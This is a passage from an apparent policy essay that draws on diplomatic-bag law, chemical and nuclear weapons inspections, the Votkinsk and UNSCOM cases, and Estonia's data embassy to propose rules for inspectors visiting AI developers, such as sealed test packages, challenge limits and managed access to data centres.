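Dikko was rescued because the crates lacked the right labels and seals. With them, the crates would have counted as a diplomatic bag on the Commission's view, and Article 27 would have forbidden anyone to open or delay them. An open-or-return rule would not have helped much more, because the diplomat could have refused to open the crates, and they would have gone back with Dikko still inside. The British government would presumably have looked for some other legal ground to save him, as Milanovic did for the police in Istanbul.

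The incident also shows why States tolerate a rule with such obvious dangers. According to the foreign secretary's statement in Hansard, Nigeria unlawfully detained a British Caledonian aircraft in Lagos, with its crew and passengers, from 5 to 7 July. Higgins (1985) observes in *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities* that States generally comply with diplomatic law because the mutual benefits are so easy to see, since nearly every host also has embassies and bags of its own abroad. A government that starts opening other States' bags can expect them to open its own.

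### Scanning, sniffer dogs and the 1989 draft

A host that may not open a bag might still want to X-ray it. Neither Vienna convention mentions X-rays. Britain told the Commission that no rule of international law prevented a host from X-raying bags, but Britain did not do so itself. According to Hansard, a minister said in November 1984 that officials checked only the external marks on incoming diplomatic bags. Hansard also records an answer that Britain did not let other countries X-ray British bags.

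The United Nations General Assembly asked the Commission in 1976 to study new rules on couriers and bags. Under a provisional draft from 1986, a host with serious reasons for suspicion could ask to examine the bag electronically and, if the result did not satisfy it, ask for the bag to be opened. If the sender refused either request, the host could require the bag's return. The Commission put much of this text in square brackets because its members could not agree on it.

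Governments also disagreed about scanning. Britain would accept it only if the host had good reason to suspect the particular bag and the scan did not reveal the contents of any communication. The sender also had to have the chance to send a representative and the option of taking the bag back unexamined. Britain also wanted the consular open-or-return rule to cover diplomatic bags. A larger group of governments, including Brazil, the Soviet Union, New Zealand and the Nordic countries, opposed all scanning.

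Yankov doubted that the conditions would work, because a sender could hardly verify that a scan had left its documents secret. Only States with comparable technology could be satisfied with a promise of secrecy, and most States would not have that technology in the foreseeable future.

The Commission's final draft, in 1989, exempted the bag from examination "directly or through electronic or other technical devices". The Commission said that new and very sophisticated equipment might breach the confidentiality of the contents, and that only the most developed States had it. The commentary still allowed an external check of the marks and, if the host suspected that a bag contained drugs, non-intrusive methods such as sniffer dogs, which can detect drugs without revealing what a letter says.

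Yankov had offered the Commission a choice between forbidding hosts to challenge any bag, keeping the open-or-return rule for consular bags only, and extending that rule to all bags. The Commission considered extending it, but some members wanted the stricter diplomatic rule for every bag. The Commission kept the existing rule for each kind of bag, as a compromise that more States might accept. It added that any two States could agree to treat consular bags like diplomatic ones, or the reverse.

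The Commission recommended a conference to turn the compromise into a treaty, but the General Assembly never convened the conference. Denza blames the Commission for pursuing uniform protection for nearly all couriers and bags without first settling whether States wanted uniformity. Western governments had consistently said they did not, because the existing conventions already struck the right balance. Only a few States favoured a new convention, and the talks were deadlocked by 1992. In 1995 the Assembly closed the subject, remarking that it might be suitable for codification later.

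The 1989 draft is therefore not binding, although Denza thinks its ban on scanning reflected and helped clarify State practice. She also notes that governments now worry less about bags because they send fewer sensitive messages in them and have become more concerned about interception and leaks of electronic messages.

### What a refusal tells the host

The open-or-return rule gives each side a choice, and each choice costs something.

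| Step | Effect on the host | Effect on the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Request to open | Reveals its suspicion, and perhaps that it has an informant | Learns of the suspicion and loses time |
| Opening | Sees what kind of things are inside | Loses some secrecy but keeps the delivery |
| Refusal and return | Learns little, but keeps the package out | Keeps its secrets but loses the delivery |

Treating a refusal as an admission of guilt would usually be a mistake, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 10 of every 100 suspect bags are abusive, and that their senders always refuse to open them. Suppose also that honest senders refuse half the time, because they have confidential papers to protect or object on principle. The host then sees 55 refusals, 10 from abusers and 45 from honest senders. A refusal therefore raises the chance of abuse from 10% to about 18%, and a host that treated every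 refusal as proof would be wrong in 45 cases out of 55.

In general, if *p* is the share of suspect bags that are abusive and *h* is the share of honest senders who refuse, the chance that a refused bag is abusive is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*). With *p* at 10%, nearly everything depends on how often honest senders refuse:

| Honest senders who refuse | Chance that a refused bag is abusive |
|---|---|
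| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have collected real ones, but they suggest that open-or-return works much better as a barrier than as a detector. In the example it turns away all 10 abusive bags along with 45 honest ones, and the host never has to work out which are which. Since most of the bags turned away are honest, it makes sense that the convention attaches no further penalty to a refusal.

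A second refusal from the same sender need not add much evidence of abuse. A government that refuses on principle will refuse every time, so its later refusals are no more suspicious than its first. If honest senders instead decided each time by tossing a coin, two refusals in a row would raise the chance of abuse to about 31%.

The assumption that abusers always refuse is probably the weakest part of the example. A smuggler who has hidden something well may be happy to open the bag. If half the abusers did so, 5 of the 50 refused bags and 5 of the 50 opened ones would be abusive. Both shares are 10%, so the host would learn nothing from whether a sender refused, and 5 abusive bags would get through. This matters little if the forbidden object is a man in a crate, whom opening the bag would reveal, but it matters a great deal for electronics, because a guard can't tell what a laptop's software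 will do by looking at the laptop.

### Sealed tests and devices at the developer's gate

OpenAI currently avoids the problem by supplying the devices its outside assessors use, so they have to put their tests on the company's machines. An inspectorate that wanted to keep its tests secret until it ran them, or to use its own measuring instruments, would need a way to bring in sealed items.

The open-or-return rule suits packages that inspectors bring into a developer's building quite well. The inspectorate would mark and seal each package and give the developer a list with its serial number, weight and general purpose. A developer with a serious reason for suspicion could ask an inspector to open the package in front of its security staff, and the inspector could either do so or take the package away. In both cases the developer could keep out a device it distrusts without being able to read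 what is on it. That should address its main fear, which is that a transmitter would send information out of the building.

The agreement would have to define "opening" for electronic storage. If the tests are on an encrypted drive, an inspector can take the drive out of its box and show it to a guard without revealing any questions, but unlocking the files would reveal them all. The right to see a package opened should therefore cover the object and its casing but not the data. The inspectorate could also give the developer a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short number that changes if anyone alters them. The developer can't work out the questions from the fingerprint, but can use it to confirm afterwards that the inspectors used the tests they brought.

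A developer could still reasonably worry about malicious software, which it can't detect by looking at a drive's casing. The remedy is to control what the drive may be connected to. Inspectors could open the files on an isolated computer in their own room and pass only plain text to the model, so that no outside program runs on the developer's systems.

The seal protects a test only until the inspectors use it. Once they run the questions on a model on the developer's hardware, the developer can record them and could train a later model on them. Inspectors should assume that the developer knows every test they have run, and should bring more questions than they need so that some remain for the next visit.

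The Commission's argument against scanning applies here in part. An X-ray may show an undeclared radio inside a sensor but won't reveal encrypted files, so scanning would expose less than it would with a bag of letters. But it could reveal the design of the inspectorate's instruments, and a leading AI company may well have better laboratories than its inspectors, much as the most developed States had the best scanners in 1989. Britain's old conditions would be a reasonable compromise. Guards would need a specific suspicion and an inspector present, and the inspectorate could choose to take the device away unexamined. Checks that test for only one thing, as a sniffer dog does, could be routine. For example, guards could compare a package's weight with the declared figure, or use a detector to see whether it is transmitting.

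Inspectors' packages, like diplomatic bags, should be protected only if they are correctly marked. The developer's guards could search any package that lacks an intact seal or an entry on the list, as they would ordinary luggage. This would give the guards a clear test, which the Stansted case shows can be useful. But a clerk can forget a label, so inspectors should be able to withdraw an unmarked package before anyone searches it.

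A device from abroad also has to pass the host State's customs officers. If they had the same right of challenge, the inspectorate could face two challenges to one package. An agreement could let a developer's representative attend any opening at the border. Both sides would then put a new seal on the package before it travelled to the site.

### Challenges as a way to stall

A consular host gains little by sending a legitimate bag home, and it risks the same treatment for its own bags. A developer that rejects an inspector's device faces no such risk, and it gains time if it is hiding something. If a visit lasts ten working days and each replacement device takes two days to arrive, five challenges in a row would use up the visit, though each might look reasonable on its own.

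The simplest limit is a fixed number of challenges per visit. A developer whose suspicion proves correct should keep its challenge, or it would hesitate to use the last one even when it had good evidence. The number should rise with the number of packages. Otherwise a dishonest inspectorate could bring twenty suspicious-looking boxes, wait until the developer used up its challenges on harmless ones, and then carry in the harmful one.

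The developer should challenge a package when it arrives, rather than wait until inspectors want to use it, and should give its reason in writing, which the convention does not require of a host. The two sides should settle the challenge within hours and add any lost days to the visit. Meanwhile, the developer should preserve its logs and model files so that it can't use the delay to alter or delete them. Inspectors can start on interviews and documents while they wait.

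Spare devices would make a rejection less disruptive and let the developer check for tampering. Suppose the inspectorate brings four identical sensors. The developer picks one at random for the inspectors to use and takes the other three apart. If the inspectorate had tampered with all four, the developer would find out. If it had tampered with only one, the developer would have a 75% chance of taking that one apart and finding the tampering. This assumes that a careful examination would reveal the tampering, which is far from certain with modern chips. The inspectors could not use the three sensors afterwards, because the developer might have altered them.

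The same method works less well for tests. An inspectorate could bring several sealed sets of questions and let the developer open one, but the developer would then learn what kind of questions to expect in the others. Chemical weapons inspectors have an easier task, since the States they inspect can approve their equipment in advance, and an instrument still works after the inspected side has seen its design.

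For tests, a neutral examiner is probably the better answer. The consular convention provides for no such examiner, so either the host's officials see the contents or the bag is sent back. An examiner whom both sides had accepted before the visit could open a challenged package out of the developer's sight and report only whether it matched the list. Honest inspectors would then have much less reason to refuse. In the earlier example, if the share of honest inspectors who refused fell from half to a tenth, the chance that a refused package was abusive would rise from 18% to 53%. That is still close to even, so a refusal should still lead to nothing worse than exclusion of the package and a note in the inspectors' report.

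The examiner would have to understand both hardware and AI tests, and would become an attractive target for anyone trying to steal the questions. The examiner would also have to be within a few hours of the site, because sending a package away for a week to be examined would harm the inspection as much as sending the package home.

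## How weapons inspectors' offices, papers and equipment are protected

Chemical weapons inspectors rarely need a neutral examiner at the gate, because States approve their equipment long before an inspection begins. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans the weapons and created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention's drafters borrowed the protections that diplomats have under the 1961 convention. They also added rules to protect the inspected State and its factories from the inspectors, a kind of rule that consular law had little need for. Most of these rules are in an annex on verification, which the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* treats as being as binding as the main articles.

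### Accepting and rejecting inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part II*, the Technical Secretariat, the organisation's staff, sends every member State a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities and qualifications. After acknowledging the list, a State has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing, without having to give a reason. Anyone it doesn't reject in that time is accepted. A State may also object later to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the State has been notified of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone named on the team list.

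In the fastest inspections, a State may learn the site to be inspected only 12 hours before the team reaches the border. It can still reject inspectors it dislikes, but it must do so before it knows what they will be looking for. This is a good answer to the problem that Article 23 of the consular convention would create at an AI site. States must also give accepted inspectors visas valid for at least two years, so they can't easily use a visa refusal to keep them out later. If a State rejects so many people that the work suffers, the organisation's Director-General refers the matter to its Executive Council of member States.

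### Offices, papers and samples

During an inspection, inspectors have a diplomat's immunity from arrest and the criminal courts. Their offices and living quarters have the same protection as a diplomat's home, which is stronger than a consulate's. Their papers and records are inviolable, and they may use codes to communicate with the Secretariat. Samples and approved equipment are also inviolable, subject to the checks the convention allows.

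The inspected State gets several rights in return. Its representatives may accompany the inspectors and watch everything they do, but may not delay them. The State's or the plant's staff take the photographs the inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy. The staff also normally take the samples, while the inspectors watch. The State may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, and it may ask for copies of the data the inspectors gather about the plant.

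Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team must hand over its written preliminary findings and a list of the samples, copied documents and other material it will take away. The team leader signs this document. The State's representative countersigns to show that he has seen it, but this does not let him veto what the team takes.

The inspectors' papers are therefore inviolable, and the inspected State may not seize or read a notebook. But the State can have the raw data, so much of the evidence in the papers is not secret from it. The same division would suit AI inspections, because a developer would learn little from a copy of its own access log but a lot from an inspector's note about which entries looked odd. The signed list helps both sides, because an inspector would struggle to explain an unlisted drive, and the developer would struggle to claim later that the team had taken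 something else.

The chemical rules are weaker on interviews. Inspectors may question plant staff only with the State's representatives present, and the representatives may object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the State in writing, and the team may record any refusal in its report. An employee who knows about a violation is unlikely to describe it in front of the people responsible. OpenAI creates a similar difficulty by requiring Apollo's team to involve the company before talking to some employees. Baker and colleagues expect an early AI regime to rely on interviews, and any regime that does so should allow private ones.

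A State that suspects inspectors of abusing their privileges must consult the Director-General to establish what happened and prevent a repetition. The Director-General may waive an inspector's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the convention's work. Under the same rules, an AI inspector who stole a model would be immune from the local courts until a waiver was granted, so the narrower consular immunity, which covers only official acts, still looks better for AI inspectors.

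### Approved equipment and a line to headquarters

The Secretariat draws up a list of the equipment inspectors may need, and the conference of all member States approves it. The Secretariat keeps the equipment in its custody, calibrates it and protects it against tampering. It also attaches documents and devices that prove each item is genuine.

When the team arrives, the inspected State may check the equipment at the border in the inspectors' presence. It may exclude an item only if the item lacks its proof of approval or doesn't match its approved description. The check doesn't extend the deadlines for the inspection. The State may also check the equipment when it leaves the country.

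This procedure gives the inspected side far less opportunity to stall than the open-or-return rule does, because the main argument over equipment takes place at a conference, before anyone knows which site the equipment will go to. But a list that needs the agreement of nearly every government can only change slowly, while AI hardware changes every year or so. An AI inspectorate could ask the conference to approve what a device may measure and transmit, and let a technical committee approve particular models.

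Chemical inspectors are not allowed to operate a plant themselves. If they want to see a machine run, they ask the plant's representative to run it. An AI inspector could likewise choose a command and watch an engineer type it, without ever controlling a computer that holds the weights. The inspector would need to understand the system well enough to notice a faked result.

Throughout their stay, the inspectors have the right to communicate with headquarters using their own approved equipment. They may also ask the State for access to other lines.

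### Managed access

A member State of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for a challenge inspection of another if it suspects a breach. The inspected State can't simply refuse, even if the site has never made chemical weapons and holds other secrets. The convention's *Verification Annex, Part X* protects those secrets through managed access, under which the inspectors and the inspected State negotiate what the inspectors may see inside the site.

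The inspected State may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

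The State must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it withholds is unrelated to the suspected breach, for example by lifting a corner of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its secrets as an excuse to conceal a violation.

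Inspectors, in turn, must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected breach, or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

This is probably the most useful thing an AI regime could take from arms control, because it protects a developer's secrets without keeping inspectors out of the data centre. Some of the methods need little change. A chemical test that shows only whether a substance is present resembles a check that shows only whether the stored weights match a declared fingerprint. Random selection also works well in a large data centre. Suppose a hall has 5,000 racks and 2% of them are running undeclared work. If inspectors choose *n* racks at random, the chance of picking at least one of those is roughly 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 64% for 50 racks and 95% for 150. This assumes that the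 developer can't stop the work between the choice and the inspection, and that the inspectors can tell what a rack has been doing.

Covering or logging off the computers at a chemical plant usually doesn't hinder an inspection, but at an AI site the computers are what the inspectors came to see. An AI agreement would therefore have to list the records that the developer can never cover, such as the logs showing which programs ran on which chips.

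The timetable for challenge inspections would also cause problems. An inspected State can take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the border before letting it into an undeclared site, or five days counting the 12 hours' notice. During that time, the inspectors may record and check vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or personal cars. This rule works fairly well for chemicals, which come in drums and leave traces on pipes and floors. It would be nearly useless against someone carrying a drive in a pocket, and deleting a log takes far less than five days. At an AI site, the duty to preserve records would have to start as soon as the notice arrives.

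No State requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The rules for managed access are detailed and sensible, but governments have not tested them in a real confrontation under this treaty.

### The atomic agency's bags and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that States don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a longer history of protected communication. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) makes the agency's premises and archives inviolable and forbids censorship of its official messages. The agency may use codes, couriers and sealed bags, and its bags have the same immunities as diplomatic bags, so the consular open-or-return rule doesn't apply to them. The agreement allows "appropriate security precautions" only if the State and the agency agree on them.

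Its inspectors have inviolable papers and may use codes and receive sealed bags "so far as is necessary for the effective exercise of their functions". The consular preamble states a similar purpose, but here the wording directly limits which protections an inspector can claim.

The agreement also goes further than the chemical convention in dealing with abuse. If consultation fails, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice unless the two sides choose another procedure, and they must accept the court's opinion as decisive. A State that wins may withhold the privilege that the agency abused, so long as this doesn't prevent the agency from doing its main work. Under a similar rule, an AI inspectorate that smuggled something in a sealed package could lose the right to sealed packages without losing access to the site. A court case would take too long for a visit of a few weeks,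 but a standing panel could apply the rule within days.

The agency's rules on sending data came later, in response to a failure in Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), inspections there after the 1991 Gulf War uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme that the agency's annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed. In 1997 the agency's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that includes these rules and gives inspectors wider access. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the text and counts 144 States with a protocol in force at the end of 2025.

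Article 14 of the protocol requires a State to "permit and protect free communications" between inspectors and the agency's offices. The chemical rules also protect inspectors' calls to headquarters, but Article 14 extends protection to data that the agency's own cameras, seals and measuring devices send automatically, with no inspector present. After consulting the State, the agency may use satellite links and other direct systems not otherwise used in the country.

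The transmissions must take "due account" of the need to protect commercial secrets and any design information the State considers particularly sensitive. Either side can ask for written arrangements on the details. Article 14 doesn't specify who decides when a reading is too sensitive to send. Article 7 lets the State ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, as long as the agency can still give credible assurance that there is no undeclared activity. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a strict regime against leaks, including conditions of employment for its staff and procedures for suspected breaches.

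"Due account" may be precise enough for a camera pointed at a fuel store, since its pictures reveal little about how to build a reactor. It would be too vague for AI, because the risk varies widely between devices. Readings of a building's total power use are fairly harmless, but a recording of the traffic between chips could contain the model's weights. The agreement would have to specify what each device may send, how often and in what form.

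The Additional Protocol protects inspectors from removal less strongly than the chemical convention does. A State has three months to reject a new inspector and may later ask the agency to withdraw one it has accepted, but the protocol has no rule that keeps a named inspector on a team once the State has been notified of a visit.

### Living beside the factory at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The treaty gave their offices and living quarters the same protection as a diplomat's home. The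 chemical convention later did the same for its inspectors.

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The inspectors watched the gate and the fence, measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-rayed canisters, and could look inside up to eight canisters a year, but they had no right to roam the factory. The Soviet Union could therefore keep nearly everything about how it built missiles secret, because the inspectors only had to check whether banned missiles were leaving the plant.

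The threat of retaliation protected these inspectors, as it does consuls, because each government had people at the other's plant. Watching the gate would be of limited use at an AI site, though. Inspectors could track chips, which have to arrive by lorry, but a developer can send a finished model out by cable.

In *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay, an American who led nuclear inspections in Iraq, recalls that the two sides in an American-Soviet agreement, which he doesn't name, negotiated hard over how to measure vehicles leaving a plant. They settled on a yardstick and ruled out a tape measure, in case it had some other purpose. There was some sense in this, because anyone can see that a yardstick has nothing hidden inside it. Where a simple device meets the inspectors' needs, it is worth accepting a less precise measurement to avoid an argument about what is inside a complicated one.

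### The Baghdad car park, 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq complied, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was responsible for nuclear inspections. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that an agreement on the commission's rights and immunities in Iraq took effect on 14 May 1991. A White House chronology quotes the agreement's guarantee that personnel, property and equipment could enter and leave "without delay or hindrance".

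In practice, the inspectors had very little privacy. Kay says their hotel rooms and bus were bugged, so they held private conversations while walking beside noisy roads. In a diary from September 1991, on the American document site GulfLINK (1997), an inspector mentions rooms searched daily by "more than the maid" and listening devices in a dresser lamp.

The loss of privacy could ruin an inspection. At first, the atomic agency gave Iraq at least a day's notice of where its inspectors would go, and Iraqi crews used the time to move equipment. In June, Kay told his escorts only that the team was going "toward" a base it had already visited, because the equipment now seemed to be at a place along the way. The inspectors found and photographed the Iraqis moving it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep the inspectors away from the vehicles. If the escorts had known the plan the night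 before, the equipment would probably have been gone when the team arrived.

On 23 September 1991, inspectors searched a building in Baghdad without warning and found papers on Iraq's nuclear weapons work. Iraqi soldiers took the papers and held the team for more than 12 hours, according to Stars and Stripes (1991). The inspectors then found a second set of papers and refused to give it up. Iraq would not let them leave with the papers, so the 44-member team stayed in the car park for four days.

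Iraq (1991) complained to the Security Council that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying personnel files. The Council's president replied that UNSCOM alone decided which documents were subject to inspection. According to UNSCOM, Iraq let the team leave with the papers after the Council's president threatened enforcement action by its members.

UNSCOM's immunities had been in force for four months by then, but they did not protect the first set of papers. The second set survived because 44 people refused to hand it over and the Security Council was prepared to back them with force. Inspectors from a private body could also refuse to hand over papers at a developer's site, but nobody would threaten military action on their behalf, so they would do better not to depend on a single set.

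A telephone also helped the inspectors. Kay gave an interview to the American news channel CNN while the team was still in the car park. He also faxed a report to New York and Vienna at the end of each day. When the shots were fired in June, he had telephoned Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, which reported directly to the Security Council. These messages didn't have to be secret to be useful, because they told people outside Iraq what the inspectors had found and what was happening to them. Iraq could no longer take the papers or hold the team unnoticed. An AI inspectorate would likewise need a line that the developer can't cut, even for messages that don't need to be secret.

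The papers in the car park belonged to Iraq, and a rule that makes inspectors' own papers inviolable doesn't establish whether a document they take from someone else counts as theirs. This dispute mostly doesn't arise under the chemical convention, because its inspectors normally leave with copies and samples that appear on the signed list.

### Antennas in the commission's equipment

In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the newspapers said this information had helped Washington attack the Iraqi regime in air strikes the month before. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the services' coded radio messages, but said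 UNSCOM had asked for it. The services also guarded Iraq's forbidden weapons, and American officials gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that this began in 1996 and 1997, when inspectors carried ordinary commercial equipment that recorded the messages. The recordings were carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

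Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head at the time, rejected the charge of spying, telling reporters "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). A spokesman for Kofi Annan disputed what unnamed confidants had told the press about Annan's suspicions, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

A second report, in March, was worse for the commission. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts that American technicians installed a system in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. According to the *Post*'s official sources, the technicians also hid antennas in the system to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas, and the messages were unrelated to its mandate. The White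 House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

Inspectors had good reasons to work with intelligence services. The atomic agency had almost nobody who knew how to build a nuclear weapon, so UNSCOM relied on experts lent by governments. Satellite photographs led the inspectors to buried equipment they would otherwise have missed. On UNSCOM's instructions, Kay let the services question him after his missions, because he wanted better information from them before the next one. He also worried about how this dependence would look, and the reports in 1999 proved him right.

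Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998 and banned monitoring that October, but those reports made it harder to argue that Iraq should let UNSCOM back in. In March 1999, a United Nations panel recommended that inspectors be the organisation's own employees wherever possible. This would make it harder for a government to place its own people on a team, but it would not reveal an antenna inside a device that the same government had supplied.

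A host that can't open the inspectors' equipment has to trust the inspectorate, but UNSCOM couldn't vouch for equipment it hadn't fully examined. The chemical convention's border check might not have helped, because it compares a device with its approved description. If the hidden antenna was already there when the Secretariat approved the device, every copy would match. Taking apart one device chosen at random is more likely to reveal a hidden part like this, and a developer might do so with an inspectorate's spare sensors.

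An AI developer would have similar fears about an expert on loan from a competitor or a foreign government. The inspectorate should therefore employ its inspectors directly and forbid them to report to anyone else, including their own governments. It should also control everything its devices record, because rules against keeping irrelevant material are of little use if a government that processes the recordings for the inspectors isn't bound by them.

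### Rules that depend on chemicals and missiles being physical things

Some of these protections, including the bar on removing named inspectors, the protected office and the right to call headquarters, would work at an AI site with small changes. The developer, as well as the host State, would have to accept them. Other rules work largely because chemicals and missiles are bulky, leave traces or are hard to copy.

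| Rule | Why it works for chemicals or missiles | Problem at an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps part of a sample | A few grams are enough to analyse and too few to use as a weapon | A full copy of the weights is the model itself |
| The team signs a list of what it takes | Bottles and papers are easy to count | One small file can hide inside another |
| Inspectors watch the gate | Missiles and drums need vehicles | Data can leave by cable or in a pocket |
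| Entry may take several days | Chemicals leave traces | A developer can delete logs in minutes |

Splitting samples is the hardest of these to replace. If a State disputes a laboratory result, it can test its own half of the sample. When samples leave the site, the chemical convention also requires at least two laboratories to analyse them, and unused material goes back to the Secretariat. An AI developer already has the original model, so it is the inspectors who need something to keep. They can't safely take a copy of the weights, and nobody could be sure that the inspectors had returned or deleted every copy.

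A fingerprint of a model's weights can partly replace a stored sample, because both sides can hold it and it is useless to a thief. But it can only show whether a file has changed, while a chemist can test a stored sample next year for a substance that nobody suspected this year. To run a new kind of test, inspectors need the model itself. The developer would have to keep the inspected version unchanged, in storage sealed by both sides, and let the inspectors return to run further tests there. A second team could repeat a disputed test on the same copy, much as a second laboratory does with a chemical sample.

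## Data embassies: inviolable rooms for another State's servers

An inspectorate that keeps fingerprints, access logs and test results for years needs somewhere to put its servers, and consular law and the weapons treaties offer little guidance on that. A few governments with a similar problem keep a copy of their own records on servers in another State's data centre, under an agreement that makes both the room and the data inviolable. Such a room is usually called a data embassy.

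Estonia set up the first data embassy, in Luxembourg. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia keeps no paper version of its laws or its land registry, and in 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out the country's banks, newspapers and government websites. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), the servers in Luxembourg hold the land, population and business registers and the state gazette.

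### The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg

The two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. The bill approving it, Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), reproduces the agreement's ten articles with a memorandum from Luxembourg's government. Luxembourg's parliament passed the bill that November by 58 votes to 2.

The preamble places the agreement "in the spirit of" the 1961 diplomatic convention but calls that convention "not sufficient" for hosting data, without explaining why. The memorandum adds that the centre is not legally an embassy and that the convention does not apply to it, although most of the privileges are modelled on the convention's. The likely reason is that the convention protects a building because a diplomatic mission works there, and a server room houses no mission. Without a separate agreement, Luxembourg's police could have argued that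 the room was never protected. Neither Vienna convention covers AI inspectors either, and the Estonian agreement shows that two States can fill such a gap with a fairly short text.

Luxembourg provides the premises, a "dedicated data centre space", in working order, and Estonia pays rent. Article 3 exempts the space from search, requisition, attachment and execution (the enforcement of a court judgment). No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures, much as under Article 31 of the consular convention. This makes sense because a server room may have nobody on duty to ask.

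Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the room as well as it protects its own property. The memorandum interprets this as requiring NATO's physical security standards, which are easier to check than the consular duty to take "all appropriate steps".

Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, but authorities from both States must first agree on what the equipment is. Luxembourg therefore has some say over the hardware but none over the files.

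Under Article 6, all data and information systems that Estonia stores in the room count as its archives and are inviolable, so a file is protected whatever it contains. The article also settles the question about computers that Article 33 of the consular convention leaves open. Estonia may use encryption and diplomatic couriers, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict its communications. If communications fail because of an event outside either State's control, the centre gets the same priority as an embassy. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill thought an online attack fairly unlikely because the centre would have no link to the internet, according to Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023).

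The agreement gives no immunities to people. A consular officer may refuse to testify about official work, but an Estonian technician who came to replace a disk could not rely on this agreement to do the same. Estonia can accept that because it wants to protect the servers and the data on them. Inspectors would carry much of what they learn in their memories, so they would need personal protection from another source.

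Article 7 forbids any use of the room that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose. If Luxembourg suspected misuse, it could not enter to check, and the agreement has no equivalent of the open-or-return rule for consular bags. Luxembourg would have to negotiate and then take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each State has two months to appoint one, and if the tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either State may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The tribunal's decision is final, but choosing its members could take longer than an entire AI inspection.

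Either State may end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can take them. The drafters presumably had an invasion of Estonia in mind, but the clause would also suit an inspectorate that lost its funding or closed during a dispute.

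### Monaco, Bahrain and the Saudi draft

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament endorsed it in November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). Monaco had looked for a site at least 150 kilometres from its territory, so that one disaster would be unlikely to destroy both sets of data.

*Projet de loi No 7957* (Chambre des Députés, 2022) is stricter about entry than Estonia's text. Only Monaco's official representatives, authorised agents and judicial authorities may enter. It bars foreign officials as well as Luxembourg's unless Monaco consents. Luxembourg must give six months' notice, except in an emergency, before it sells the premises or changes the company that manages them.

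Bahrain took a different approach in its law on cloud computing for foreign customers, whether governments or private companies. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Bahrain Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) puts a customer's content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home State, if Bahrain's government has designated both that State and the data centre. The home State's courts and authorities can order the cloud company to disclose or preserve the content, and Bahrain's judges and prosecutors must enforce a final order if asked. The decree does not make any building inviolable. Bahrain can remove a State or a data centre from its list, but the law continues to apply to it for another 120 days.

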